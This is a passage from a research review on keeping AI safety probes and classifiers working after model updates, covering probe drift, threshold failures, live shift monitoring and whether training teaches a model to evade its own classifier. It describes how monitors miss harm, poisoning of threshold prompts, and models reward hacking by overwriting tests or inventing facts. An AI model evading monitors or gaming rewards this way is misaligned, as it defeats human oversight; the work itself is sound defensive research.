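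The stability of the refusal probes looks doubtful. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos trained probes on the same XSTest prompts for two Qwen2.5 models, then fine-tuned the models on 256 or 512 examples from BeaverTails. Standard probes lost 0.08 to 0.10 AUROC on the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.05 to 0.08 on the 7-billion-parameter model, which Duan had also used. These are averages over layers, while Duan reports a median that includes quantized models, so a few bad layers could explain some of the difference. The results are still a reason not to exempt refusal probes from checks. LoRA and QLoRA reduced probe performance by similar amounts when they used the same data, which casts doubt on the idea that QLoRA is especially harmful.

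### Predicting which probes will fail

A developer with many probes may not have time to check them all after each update. Duan therefore trained a predictor on information available before testing the updated model, such as the type of update, the layer, the probe's original AUROC and the distance between the average activations of the two groups. Duan scored the predictor by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order of losses is right and 0 if it is no better than chance.

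The predictor should be compared with a table of average losses, because a developer can already infer a lot from knowing that an update is LoRA rather than quantization. When Duan held out a whole family of updates, the predictor's rank correlation was 0.72, against 0.58 for the best table. For a held-out monitoring task, it was 0.67 against 0.62. For a held-out model, which is the situation a developer faces after just adopting a new one, it was 0.67 against 0.64, a smaller gap than the 0.05 margin Duan had set in advance. The benchmark had only two models, so the predictor had to learn from one and rank the losses of the other, which gave it little chance to learn what carries over between models.

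Where the predictor works, a developer who can check only 30% of the cells would find up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops with it than with the methods Duan compared it to. Duan recommends using it to decide what to check first, since a low predicted risk doesn't establish that a probe still works.

### Repairing a probe without labels

Duan refitted probes in 42 cells, and the median recovery was 98%. This is the main evidence that fine-tuning had moved the signal rather than erased it. Refitting needs labelled prompts, so Duan also tried label-free realignment.

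The developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old model and the updated one, recording a pair of activations for each prompt, *x* from the old model and *x*′ from the updated one. The developer then fits a matrix *A* so that *Ax*′ is close to *x* across all the pairs. In deployment, the system multiplies each new activation by *A* before passing it to the original probe, whose weights and labels stay unchanged. The prompts used to fit *A* were separate from those used to test the probe.

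Realignment was the first of four repair steps. The others, in order, were recalibrating the scores, training a new probe on a few labels and retraining it on all of them. A repair counted as a success if it recovered at least half the lost AUROC or brought AUROC back above 0.70. Of the 216 cells in this experiment, 105 needed no repair. Realignment succeeded in the other 111, so the more demanding steps were never needed.

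The criterion is lenient, since a probe whose AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.65 would count as repaired at 0.71, which few developers would accept. But the typical repair was much better than that. Personal-information probes had an AUROC of 0.855 on the original models and 0.853 to 0.861 after realignment, while harmful-prompt probes had 0.951 before and 0.954 to 0.958 after. Performance got worse when Duan shuffled the pairs or used a random rotation as *A*, so the repair depends on matching each prompt to itself.

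The success of realignment is a second piece of evidence for drift. *Ax*′ contains no information that wasn't already in *x*′, so realignment could not restore a fixed probe's accuracy if the updated model had lost the signal.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a similar result for probes that explain what a model's activations contain. The probes' performance fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps, and a map fitted to unlabelled pairs restored it in all nine cases. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the loss. Recovering the rest required stretching or shearing the activations along 16 to 64 directions, so rotation only partly describes the drift.

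This repair requires the developer to keep the old model, or at least its stored activations, and to choose prompts that cover the subjects the probe monitors. The matrix *A* translates new activations into those the old model would have had, so if the updated model represents a danger that the old one didn't recognise, *A* is not fitted to preserve that information. Duan's tests could not expose this failure because they used the same kinds of prompt before and after each update.

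### Probes that compare prompts with anchors

Bakker and Louizos tried to make the probe less sensitive to model updates. They chose a few hundred example prompts, called anchors, and measured the angle between a new prompt's activations and each anchor's. The probe takes this list of angles, called a relative representation, as input instead of the activations themselves. In the "global" version, they joined the activations from several layers into one vector before measuring the angles.

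After the Qwen models were fine-tuned, global anchored probes lost 0.03 to 0.04 AUROC on the smaller model, less than half as much as the standard probes lost. On the larger model, they lost at most about 0.01.

Angles stay the same when an update rotates all the activations together, but only if the anchors are also run through the updated model. Bakker and Louizos got these results with the anchors' original activations, so this doesn't explain them. When they recomputed the anchors, the global probes improved slightly in two settings and got worse in the others, with losses on the smaller model reaching 0.065. Anchored probes that read one layer at a time lost more than standard probes on the larger model, up to 0.13. Joining the layers therefore probably accounts for much of the benefit, perhaps because a badly affected layer matters less when the others are present. The comparison doesn't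 include a standard probe trained on the same joined layers, which would test this.

Anchors also allow a developer to move a probe to a different model, because the number of angles depends only on the number of anchors. Ordinary probes can't be moved this way, even when both models' activations have the same length. Between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, ordinary probes did no better than chance on trivia questions, while anchored probes transferred well. Detecting unsafe answers was harder. On BeaverTails, anchored probes averaged an AUROC of 0.95 on the model they were trained on and 0.86 on other models in a group of six. On two models from outside the group, Gemma 3 12B and GPT-OSS-20B, they scored 0.63 and 0.58. Those two models gave very few unsafe answers, so the estimates are rough, but both are too low to justify deploying the probe without testing it first.

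A simpler probe may transfer better than a carefully fitted one. Alpman (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, transferred probes between six models using only unlabelled text. The best were mean-shift probes, which matched or beat logistic regression. Their weights are the difference between the average activations of the two groups the probe separates. Alpman also found that a closer match between two models' activations didn't guarantee better transfer, so a developer should measure the probe's accuracy directly.

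### Why added noise is weaker evidence

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues trained a probe to detect toxic comments from a vector that a Qwen model computed for each comment. To simulate a model update, they scaled every vector to length 1, added random noise, and rescaled the result. With noise of 0.02 per coordinate, the probe's AUROC fell from 85% to 50%, but its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its wrong verdicts had a confidence above 0.8.

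A logistic probe's confidence is high whenever its score is far from zero, even if its verdict is wrong. Adding noise ε to an activation vector changes the score by *w* · ε, where *w* is the probe's weight vector, and this change is positive about as often as it is negative. The noise can therefore reverse many verdicts without pulling the scores towards zero. A real update that moves activations a long way along *w* could have the same effect, so confidence is a poor sign of whether a probe still works.

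The collapse in AUROC is less informative about real updates. The paper equates noise of 0.02 with a rotation of about 1°, but that is the noise in each of 896 coordinates, so its total length is about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6. Adding it to a vector of length 1 rotates the vector by about 31°.

Real activations can move that far without ruining a probe. Tsatsos found that over a long run of training, the activations for individual prompts turned by roughly 16° to 38°, yet the frozen probes kept nearly all their accuracy. A real update applies the same new weights to every prompt, so similar prompts tend to move together. Random noise moves each comment independently, so it separates comments that used to be close together, and no realignment can undo this. Noise also spreads evenly over all directions, including those in which real activations hardly vary and to which a probe may be very sensitive.

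Sahoo and colleagues also simulated an update by adding one fixed vector to every comment, and report that AUROC collapsed then too. This result is hard to reconcile with their formula, since the same small shift changes every score by nearly the same amount and should leave the ranking almost intact. They acknowledge in their appendix that the simulated drift may not resemble drift from real updates.

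### Longer training and larger models

Duan tested small adapters on small models. Tsatsos tested much heavier fine-tuning on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek had distilled its reasoning model R1 into each one by fine-tuning it on 800,000 examples curated with R1. Each base model also had a chat version from its original developer. Tsatsos trained probes on the base models and ran them unchanged on the distilled and chat versions.

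The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, and AUROC on the second set of prompts changed by −0.015 to +0.053. On the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, more than the 82% to 86% expected from the angles if the clouds of activations were round. Part of the rotation was therefore probably at right angles to *w*, where it doesn't affect the probe's scores. The scores still shifted on the distilled models. At an unchanged threshold, the probes flagged 38% to 68% of harmless but alarming prompts, up from a range of 29% to 42%.

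Surprisingly, probes survived fine-tuning on 800,000 examples, even though a few hundred damaged those of Bakker and Louizos. One possible reason is that the probes used activations from different tokens and layers. Tsatsos averaged activations over the last eight tokens of a plain prompt and chose the layers that best separated the groups. Duan used only the final token of a prompt in chat format, at six fixed layers. The model is about to start its answer at that token, so training it to answer differently may change the activations there more than elsewhere. Varying only the token position in an experiment could settle this.

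The stages of training that follow the base version of a model seem to make the signal easier for probes to read. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) compares the base version of the open model OLMo-3 with the versions produced by supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences, and with the final version. Probes fitted separately to each later version made fewer errors at detecting true statements than probes fitted to the base model, at both 7 and 32 billion parameters. Sahoo and colleagues report that instruction tuning instead makes toxic and harmless comments harder to separate, but they compared a base model of 0.6 billion parameters with a tuned model of 4 billion. The OLMo-3 comparison is more convincing because it keeps the size fixed, although it included no frozen probes.

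The clearest case where drift isn't the whole explanation comes from reinforcement learning. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) followed another OLMo-3 model through 2,400 steps of training on a coding reward. Their probes read which item belongs with which name in a list, so they aren't safety probes. A frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and refitting raised it only to 0.792, recovering 52% of the loss. The remaining loss could mean that some of the information was gone or that a linear probe could no longer read it. Other reinforcement learning runs may hardly change the model. Tsatsos left reinforcement learning out of the main experiment because the available checkpoints had activations almost identical to those of their base models. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026)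 reports that a newly fitted probe can still find the harmful signal even when the training reward includes a probe's score.

Most of these probes classify the prompt, but many deployed classifiers also have to classify the answer. Duan's small test of probes on answers (12 cells) found an average loss of 0.082 AUROC, compared with 0.030 for probes on prompts. If further tests confirm that difference, the main benchmark understates how much fine-tuning degrades probes that monitor outputs.

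There is even less evidence from production systems. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash on new kinds of input without changing the model. A linear probe that averaged over all the tokens missed 14% of short attack prompts and 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts, while the design they selected missed 9% of the short ones and 3% of the long ones. An update that lets users submit longer prompts could therefore make a probe fail even if the model's activations on short prompts did not change.

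## How can a deployer tell that a frozen classifier has gone stale?

A deployer can run stored harmless prompts through the updated policy model and count how many the frozen classifier now flags. The count needs no new labels, and it detects a failure that AUROC misses, in which the classifier still ranks harmful items above harmless ones but its threshold is in the wrong place. The count doesn't measure recall, which requires labelled harmful examples.

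### When the ranking holds and the threshold fails

Suppose a classifier's scores on harmless outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. An update to the policy model then raises the mean to 0.6 and the standard deviation to 1.2. The same threshold is now (2.33 − 0.6) / 1.2 = 1.44 standard deviations above the mean, so the classifier flags about 7.5% of harmless outputs. In a million harmless outputs, false alarms rise from 10,000 to about 75,000.

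Suppose also that harmful outputs used to score 3 on average, with the same spread, and that the update likewise multiplies their scores by 1.2 and adds 0.6. The ranking of outputs doesn't change, so AUROC stays at 0.98. Recall at the frozen threshold rises from 75% to 94%, but only because the classifier now flags many more outputs, including harmless ones.

The reverse update subtracts 0.6 from every score and divides the result by 1.2. AUROC is again 0.98, but the threshold now flags 0.03% of harmless outputs and only 35% of harmful ones. This failure is more dangerous, and it is harder to notice because users complain about wrongful refusals, while a drop in flags looks like an improvement.

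### Sixteen updates to public models

Shire and Kim looked for both failures in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and applied the probe and threshold unchanged to the next version of the model. They say a guardrail "fails closed" if its false-positive rate at least doubles and "fails open" if the rate falls by at least half. They tested 16 updates, two of them on a second dataset, for 18 test cases in total. Because a few high-scoring harmless prompts determine the threshold, they split the harmless prompts into calibration and test sets 1,000 times and averaged the results.

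Ten cells failed closed, one failed open, and seven stayed between the two limits. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058, and none of the 18 cells was stale by Duan's AUROC criteria. These six cells show the range:

| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Recall before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3%, 68.1% | 0.920, 0.921 |
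| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0%, 57.0% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37.1%, 42.7% | 0.909, 0.913 |
| OLMo 2 7B, fine-tuned to preference-trained | 1.05 | 82.9%, 83.7% | 0.986, 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |

In the top row, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The multiplier is slightly higher than the ratio of those two figures because it averages the ratios from the 1,000 divisions. In the bottom row, the only cell that failed open, recall halved while AUROC fell by 0.004. The first four rows use a different dataset from the last two, so recall can't be compared between the two groups.

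The study's two phases had very different results. In the first, six of the seven updates turned a base model into an instruction-tuned one, and eight of nine cells failed closed. In the second, most updates started from models that already had instruction tuning; two of nine cells failed closed and one failed open. The phases also used different datasets, and the first phase's probes read bare prompts while most of the second's read prompts in chat format, so the results don't establish that later updates do less damage. Shire and Kim chose the second phase's updates by a rule fixed before any evaluation scores existed, so that phase is probably the better guide to how often a threshold fails.

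The direction of failure can also depend on how the developer builds the probe. In the main tests of the second phase, Shire and Kim averaged activations over the user's message. When they used only the last token and selected the layer again, no cell failed closed and two more failed open.

Strict thresholds are more fragile because a small change in the scores changes the far tail of the distribution by a larger factor. In the example above, a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate would flag 19% after the update, which is 3.8 times the target, compared with 7.5 times for the stricter threshold. In the experiments, only five cells failed closed at a 5% target, and one failed open.

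A small update can be as disruptive as a large one. Shire and Kim also fine-tuned a Mistral model on three datasets, and for each dataset the false-positive rate was further from its target after 25 training steps than after 100 or 400. They did only one training run per dataset, but the result is a reason to check the threshold even after a minor update.

### Estimating the rate without labels

The mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores explain most of the change in the false-positive rate. Statisticians call these the first two moments of a distribution. A deployer can score the same stored harmless prompts before and after the update, calculate the two moments each time (μ₀ and σ₀ before, μ₁ and σ₁ after), and estimate how far the rate has moved at the frozen threshold *T*:

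estimated change = [1 − Φ((*T* − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((*T* − μ₀)/σ₀)]

Each bracket is the share of a normal curve above the threshold. In the example, the estimate is 7.5% / 1% = 7.5. Shire and Kim's check raises an alarm if the estimate is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

The change in spread matters as well as the change in the mean. In 63 tests from the second phase, a model using both predicted the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of cases, compared with 73% for a model using the mean alone. The rate had barely changed in most of these tests, and in the 22 where it had, the figures were 77% and 41%. The model using both took the mean and spread from the same prompts whose false-positive rate it was explaining, so it shows what caused the change but doesn't forecast it.

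The alarm is a fairer test, because Shire and Kim calculated its moments on one set of harmless prompts and measured the false-positive rate on another. They tried it on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from the first phase, about two thirds of which had a rate that doubled or halved. They compared it with three alternatives:

| Check | Share of damaged cells flagged | Share of undamaged cells wrongly flagged |
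|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 0% |
| Two-moment estimate | 91.8% | 10.2% |
| Direct count of flags on stored prompts | 93.6% | 11.4% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 45.7% |

The AUROC rule, which uses Duan's limits, almost never raised an alarm, since ranking was not the problem. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the score at which the old and new cumulative distributions differ most, and raises an alarm if the gap is too large to be chance. It catches nearly all the damage, but it also responds to changes in the middle of the distribution, which affect no decisions because they are far below the threshold.

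Counting flags directly works about as well as the two-moment estimate and doesn't assume a normal curve, so most deployers could simply count. The difficulty is the number of prompts it takes. In *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026), a rule of thumb gives the number of harmless examples *n* needed to measure a false-positive rate *p* to within a relative error *r*:

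*n* ≈ 4 / (*r*² *p*)

Measuring a 1% rate to within a quarter of its value takes 6,400 examples, and measuring a 0.1% rate with the same relative precision takes 64,000. With 1,000 examples, a true rate of 1% could easily be measured as anything from 0.4% to 1.6%. The two-moment estimate uses every score, not just the few near the threshold, which may be why it stays accurate on small sets.

Agents make false alarms harder to count, because a single task can give the classifier dozens of chances to raise one. If it wrongly flags 1% of steps and its errors are independent, it will flag about 40% of harmless tasks that take 50 steps. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) therefore argues that deployers should measure the false-alarm rate per task. This leaves a smaller sample. One benchmark of web agents had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting the threshold. A classifier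 that wrongly flags 10% of tasks would flag none of the 23 about 9% of the time, so a result of zero false alarms wouldn't establish that the rate was below 10%.

Shire and Kim tested only probes, and a text classifier needs a slightly different procedure. If it reads only the prompt, its scores on stored prompts can't change when the policy model does. If it reads answers, rescoring the old model's stored answers would also give the same numbers. The deployer has to generate new answers to the stored prompts with the updated model, check that these answers are still harmless, and then score them.

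### Re-setting the threshold

If the false-positive rate has changed, the simplest repair is to choose a new threshold that flags the intended share of the stored harmless prompts. In the example, the new threshold is 0.6 + 1.2 × 2.33 = 3.40. This repair brought the false-positive rate to within 2% of its target in all nine cells of Shire and Kim's first phase.

In the example, the repair also returns recall to 75%, because the update changed harmful and harmless scores by the same rule. A real update may change them differently, so the repair may not fully restore recall. On the Mistral model whose false-positive rate had risen to 15%, recall fell from 39.6% before the update to 35.1% after the repair, and on the second dataset it fell from 71.3% to 62.6%. In the other first-phase cells, recall after the repair was close to its old value or higher.

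A security team may have several systems that act on the same score at different thresholds, so Berlin re-sets the whole scale at each release. A score of 0.5, for example, then always corresponds to a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On held-out credit card transactions, the false-positive rates were within 2.3% of their targets, which ranged from 10% down to 0.1%. Berlin points out that a detector with terrible recall could pass the same test, so the team has to compare recall separately.

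The repair works only if the stored prompts resemble real traffic. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set detectors to flag 5% of prompts from a curated instruction dataset, then ran them on prompts from real users. One detector flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of the harmless user prompts, depending on the model it was applied to. Thresholds set on one collection of real prompts transferred better to another, though not exactly. Alpman found a similar problem with XSTest's safe but alarming prompts, where a threshold set to flag 5% of unrelated harmless text flagged 27% to 31%.

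Deployers need to measure false positives separately on prompts that sound alarming but are harmless. When Microsoft updated Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini, the false-positive rate on Shire and Kim's main dataset rose by only 17%, but the probe flagged XSTest's safe prompts 2.2 times as often. Checking only ordinary prompts would have missed that larger increase.

Realignment, Duan's label-free map from the new model's activations back to the old model's, doesn't reliably make the old threshold work again. Shire and Kim tried it with the threshold frozen. AUROC was acceptable in every case, with or without realignment. But the false-positive rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests with a map fitted by regularised least squares, and in 13 of 27 with a map limited to rotations and reflections.

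One reason may be that regularised least squares tends to pull predictions towards the average, although Shire and Kim's tests of this explanation gave mixed results. If the mapped scores kept their order but had 10% less spread, AUROC would not change, but a threshold of 2.33 would flag 0.5% of harmless prompts instead of 1%. A deployer who realigns a probe should therefore measure the false-positive rate again and may need to reset the threshold.

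Resetting the threshold also works only if the stored prompts are harmless. If someone adds harmful prompts to the set, the repair counts them as harmless and raises the threshold until only the intended share of the set is flagged. High-scoring harmful prompts can fill that share, leaving the threshold above almost every other prompt's score. In Shire and Kim's tests, contaminating 1% of a 1,000-prompt set reduced recall to 1.7% or less. The false-positive rate looks fine after such an attack, so the deployer has to control who can edit the set.

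Using recent traffic instead of stored prompts carries a similar risk even without an attacker. A deployer could record the share of traffic the classifier flagged before the update, then choose a new threshold that flags the same share afterwards. This worked well when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5% after the update, the new threshold was too high, and recall fell to between 21% and 32%.

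### Monitoring live traffic

Stored prompts isolate the effect of a model update, but they can't show a change in what users ask for. To detect such a change, a deployer can monitor the classifier's scores on live traffic. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested this on four text classifiers, including Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks. A monitor used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to compare the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference.

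The monitor succeeded in 86.8% of 800 runs, meaning that it raised an alarm after the change began and raised none on a matching stream with no change. It raised an alarm in every run, so all the failures were false alarms, either before the change or on the matching stream. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. The delay depended on both the classifier and the change. With Llama Guard, the monitor took an average of 94 prompts to detect a mix of languages and 28 to detect adversarial suffixes, which are strings of characters that an attacker adds to a prompt to lower its score. With a small classifier based on DeBERTa, it took 32 prompts for the mix of languages and 37 for the suffixes.

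False alarms would be a serious problem at scale. Depending on the classifier, 2% to 9.5% of the unchanged 500-prompt streams set off an alarm. A service with a million prompts a day handles 2,000 such streams, so it could expect roughly 40 to 190 false alarms daily. Traffic that mixed code, creative writing and ordinary chat raised the DeBERTa classifier's false-alarm rate from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the monitor on representative traffic lowered it to 2.6%.

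Leong also tried a sequential test based on betting. The test starts with a notional stake and converts each new score into a *p*-value, which is small if the score would be unusual in the reference data. It then multiplies the stake by 0.3 × *p*^(−0.7). An ordinary score with *p* = 0.5 roughly halves the stake, while a rare one with *p* = 0.01 multiplies it by 7.5. A run of unusual scores makes the stake grow quickly, and the test raises an alarm when the stake passes a fixed limit. False alarms fell to 1% or less for all four classifiers without separate tuning, but the test was much less sensitive on some of them. When shifted prompts gradually rose to 20% of Llama Guard's traffic, it detected the change in 13% of streams, compared with 97% for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor.

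Detecting slow, sparse changes requires a method that accumulates evidence, such as CUSUM. It keeps a running total of how far scores exceed their usual level, subtracts a small allowance at each step, and raises an alarm when the total gets too high. In a simulation, CUSUM detected a change affecting 4% of traffic after about 930 prompts, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor detected the change only when it affected 20%. But on realistic mixed traffic, one run of CUSUM raised false alarms on almost every stream, while another run of nominally the same experiment raised hardly any more than usual. Leong did not resolve the conflict. Even 4% is a large share of traffic. In the earlier example of 100 harmful outputs per million, a hundredfold increase would bring harmful outputs to only 1% of the total.

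An alarm shows that the scores have changed, not necessarily that the classifier has got worse. Most of Leong's shifted prompts were harmful, so a classifier that correctly gave them high scores would set off the monitor. The monitor also usually raised an alarm on streams of long documents meant to hide harmful passages, even though the software had cut each document to 1,000 characters, which left only harmless text in two thirds of them. Worse, the monitor can miss a real failure. When attack prompts fooled the DeBERTa classifier into giving low scores, those scores looked like the ones for ordinary traffic, and its monitor missed the attacks in 38 of 40 runs.

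### Adjusting the classifier after an alarm

Leong's system is also designed to adapt without new labels, using conformal prediction. This method uses labelled calibration examples to set a cut-off for how poorly a label may fit a prompt. For each new prompt, it keeps every label that passes, which may be "safe", "unsafe", both or neither. The system abstains unless exactly one label passes. If new prompts resemble the calibration examples, the labels kept include the true one at a chosen rate, called coverage, which is 90% here.

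An alarm means that new prompts no longer resemble the calibration examples. The system then recalculates the cut-off, giving more weight to the calibration examples that look most like the new prompts. To find the weights, it trains a second classifier to tell old prompts from new ones using their embeddings, the lists of numbers that the safety classifier computes for each prompt.

This adjustment failed for three of the four safety classifiers. Their embeddings had hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so the second classifier could perfectly separate old prompts from new ones in a sample of a few hundred. Every calibration example then looked nothing like the new traffic and received the same minimum weight, which left the cut-off almost unchanged. With paraphrased requests, ShieldGemma's coverage fell by 72.5 percentage points, and the adjustment recovered half a point. The DeBERTa classifier's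 coverage fell by 51.5 points, and the adjustment recovered 39.

Compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions raised coverage on streams of known jailbreaks from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. But a system can also raise coverage by abstaining, that is, keeping both labels, more often. Leong did not measure how often the system abstained, so the gain may not reflect better classification. The calibration examples were also all harmless and the new ones all harmful, which breaks the method's assumptions and removes its usual guarantee.

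### Recall on new kinds of harm

The false-positive rate depends only on how a classifier scores harmless traffic, so a threshold can meet its false-positive target and still miss a whole kind of attack. Tehabsim and colleagues set their thresholds on real users' prompts, then measured recall separately on twelve families of jailbreak. On Llama 3, one detector had a false-positive rate of 3.2%, below its 5% target, but it caught only 0.2% of the attacks in one suffix family, even though its AUROC on that family was 0.918.

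Those attacks scored above most harmless prompts but below the threshold. With the same detector on Llama 2, recall on this family went from 11% to 100% when the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. A small drift in the threshold could therefore take a detector from missing most of a family to catching all of it, or the reverse. Of the 16 combinations of model and activation-based detector, 11 had at least one sizeable family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more and recall below 20%.

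Sometimes changing the threshold can't fix a stale classifier. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) tested probes for models that read both images and text. On new benchmarks, average recall was only 6% to 14% with the threshold reset for a 5% false-positive rate. Using the test labels to choose the threshold raised recall only to between 7% and 15%. Probes trained on labelled examples from the new benchmarks reached 34% to 89%, so the models' representations contained useful information, but the old probes ranked the new examples badly. A deployer would have needed labels to discover this.

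An update can also lower recall in one category without being detected. Shire and Kim trained updates to lower the probe's scores on a chosen category of harmful prompts while leaving the rest of the model's behaviour nearly unchanged. For one of three target categories, recall fell by at least 10 percentage points in three of five attempts without triggering the AUROC rule or the two-moment check. Testing the probe on 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category revealed the loss every time. But Shire and Kim designed this test after seeing the attacks, and no attacker tried to evade it.

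Random audits of live traffic won't supply enough labelled harmful examples to show whether the classifier's recall has fallen. If 100 outputs per million are harmful, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged outputs would contain an average of 0.05 missed harmful outputs at 95% recall and 0.5 at 50% recall, so reviewers would usually find none in either case.

The deployer has to collect harmful examples deliberately, for instance by running known attacks on the updated policy model and labelling its answers. About 100 harmful examples of one kind are enough to measure recall on that kind to within 10 percentage points. If the updated model can work in a new language or use new tools, the old labelled set won't include the harm it can do with them, so someone has to write and label new examples.

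## Does training teach the model to get past its own classifier?

Training can teach a policy model to produce harmful outputs that its classifier misses, but only if the classifier's verdicts affect the training. Penalising flagged answers removed the unwanted behaviour almost completely in some experiments, but in others the flags became rarer while the behaviour continued. The outcome depended on how much the classifier missed at the start, whether its mistakes followed a pattern the model could learn, and how the developer applied the penalty.

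### How a verdict reaches the next model

A reward penalty is the most obvious way training could teach the model to get past its classifier. If the developer subtracts points when the classifier flags an answer, and two harmful answers do the task equally well, reinforcement learning favours the one the classifier missed.

A probe allows a more direct route, because its score is a smooth function of the policy model's activations. The developer can add the score to the training loss and calculate how to change each of the model's weights to lower it. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, separate the two effects mathematically. In simplified form, if a policy model π writes an answer *y* with classifier score *c*(*y*), the average score depends on the model's weights through two terms:

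∇E[*c*(*y*)] = E[*c*(*y*) ∇log π(*y*)] + E[∇*c*(*y*)]

The log π term changes how often the model writes each answer. The ∇*c* term changes the activations that the probe takes as input, which changes an answer's score even when its wording stays the same. A reward penalty uses only the log π term, while a loss differentiated through the probe adds the ∇*c* term. For a separate text classifier, ∇*c* is zero because the classifier's score for a given text doesn't depend on the policy model's weights.

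The developer can also drop flagged answers from each training batch, or fine-tune the next model on logs of conversations that the classifier passed. Both methods train the model only on answers that got through, though neither applies a penalty. The classifier's verdicts can also affect preference labels, if the people comparing two answers can see which one was flagged.

Even choosing between finished models can favor one whose harmful outputs the classifier misses more often. Suppose one checkpoint (a saved version of the model) gives harmful outputs 1% of the time and the classifier catches 90% of them, so it flags 0.90% of all outputs. Another checkpoint gives harmful outputs 1.2% of the time and the classifier catches 60% of them, so it flags 0.72%. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the lower flag rate gets the more harmful one, and undetected harmful outputs make up 0.48%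 of the total instead of 0.10%.

If none of these routes exists, the model still drifts, but training does not favour outputs that the classifier misses. This is the case, for example, when the developer uses the classifier only to block outputs and never trains on the filtered logs.

### Selection without intent

Training can select for outputs that the classifier misses even if the model has no information about the classifier. The earlier classifier catches 95% of harmful plain instructions (kind A) and 40% of harmful fiction (kind B). Suppose these make up 9% and 1% of the model's outputs, and the developer deletes every flagged output and trains the next model to reproduce the rest. Assume that the classifier has no false positives and that the new model copies the mix in its training data exactly.

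Out of every 100 original outputs, 0.45 are harmful outputs of kind A that passed, 0.6 are harmful outputs of kind B that passed, and 90 are harmless. The next model is therefore harmful 1.05 / 91.05 = 1.2% of the time, and more than half of that harm is kind B. The developer can then filter and train again:

| | Harmful outputs | Kind B's share of the harm | Recall | Harmful outputs missed, per million |
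|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10% | 10% | 89.5% | 10,500 |
| After one round | 1.2% | 57% | 64% | 4,200 |
| After two rounds | 0.4% | 94% | 43% | 2,400 |

The model has become much safer, and less harm gets past the classifier, but the classifier now catches less than half of the harm the model still produces. After *n* rounds, each kind of harm makes up a share of the total proportional to *s*(1 − *r*)ⁿ, where *s* is its original share and *r* is the classifier's recall on it. Overall recall therefore falls towards the recall on the kind that is hardest to catch, which is 40% here.

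A developer who still assumes 89.5% recall will underestimate the remaining harm. After two rounds, the classifier flags about 1,800 outputs per million. At 89.5% recall, that would mean about 2,000 harmful outputs per million, but the true number is about 4,200. The classifier also gives less protection if a later update makes harmful behaviour common again. If harm returned to 10% of outputs, with the same mix of harmful outputs that remained after two rounds, the classifier would miss about 57,000 per million, compared with 10,500 originally.

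Real fine-tuning doesn't copy its data this exactly. A model trained on mostly harmless examples may stop producing both kinds of harm, which would make recall matter less.

### Penalties that failed to stop cheating

Most experiments on training against a classifier study reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. These classifiers detect cheating rather than dangerous content, but in both cases training favors outputs that the classifier wrongly passes.

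In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on three tasks with such flaws. The model could overwrite the tests on programming problems, earn partial credit in medical chats by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, and score points for detail in biographies by inventing facts. They did not prompt or prepare the model to cheat, and they ran every configuration with ten random seeds.

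The programming task used two classifiers, a probe trained on examples of deception from other settings and an LLM judge, Qwen3 235B. The model lost as many points for a flag as it earned for a correct solution. Most runs still ended in cheating. After training, the model's honest performance was slightly higher than before with the judge and slightly lower with the probe.

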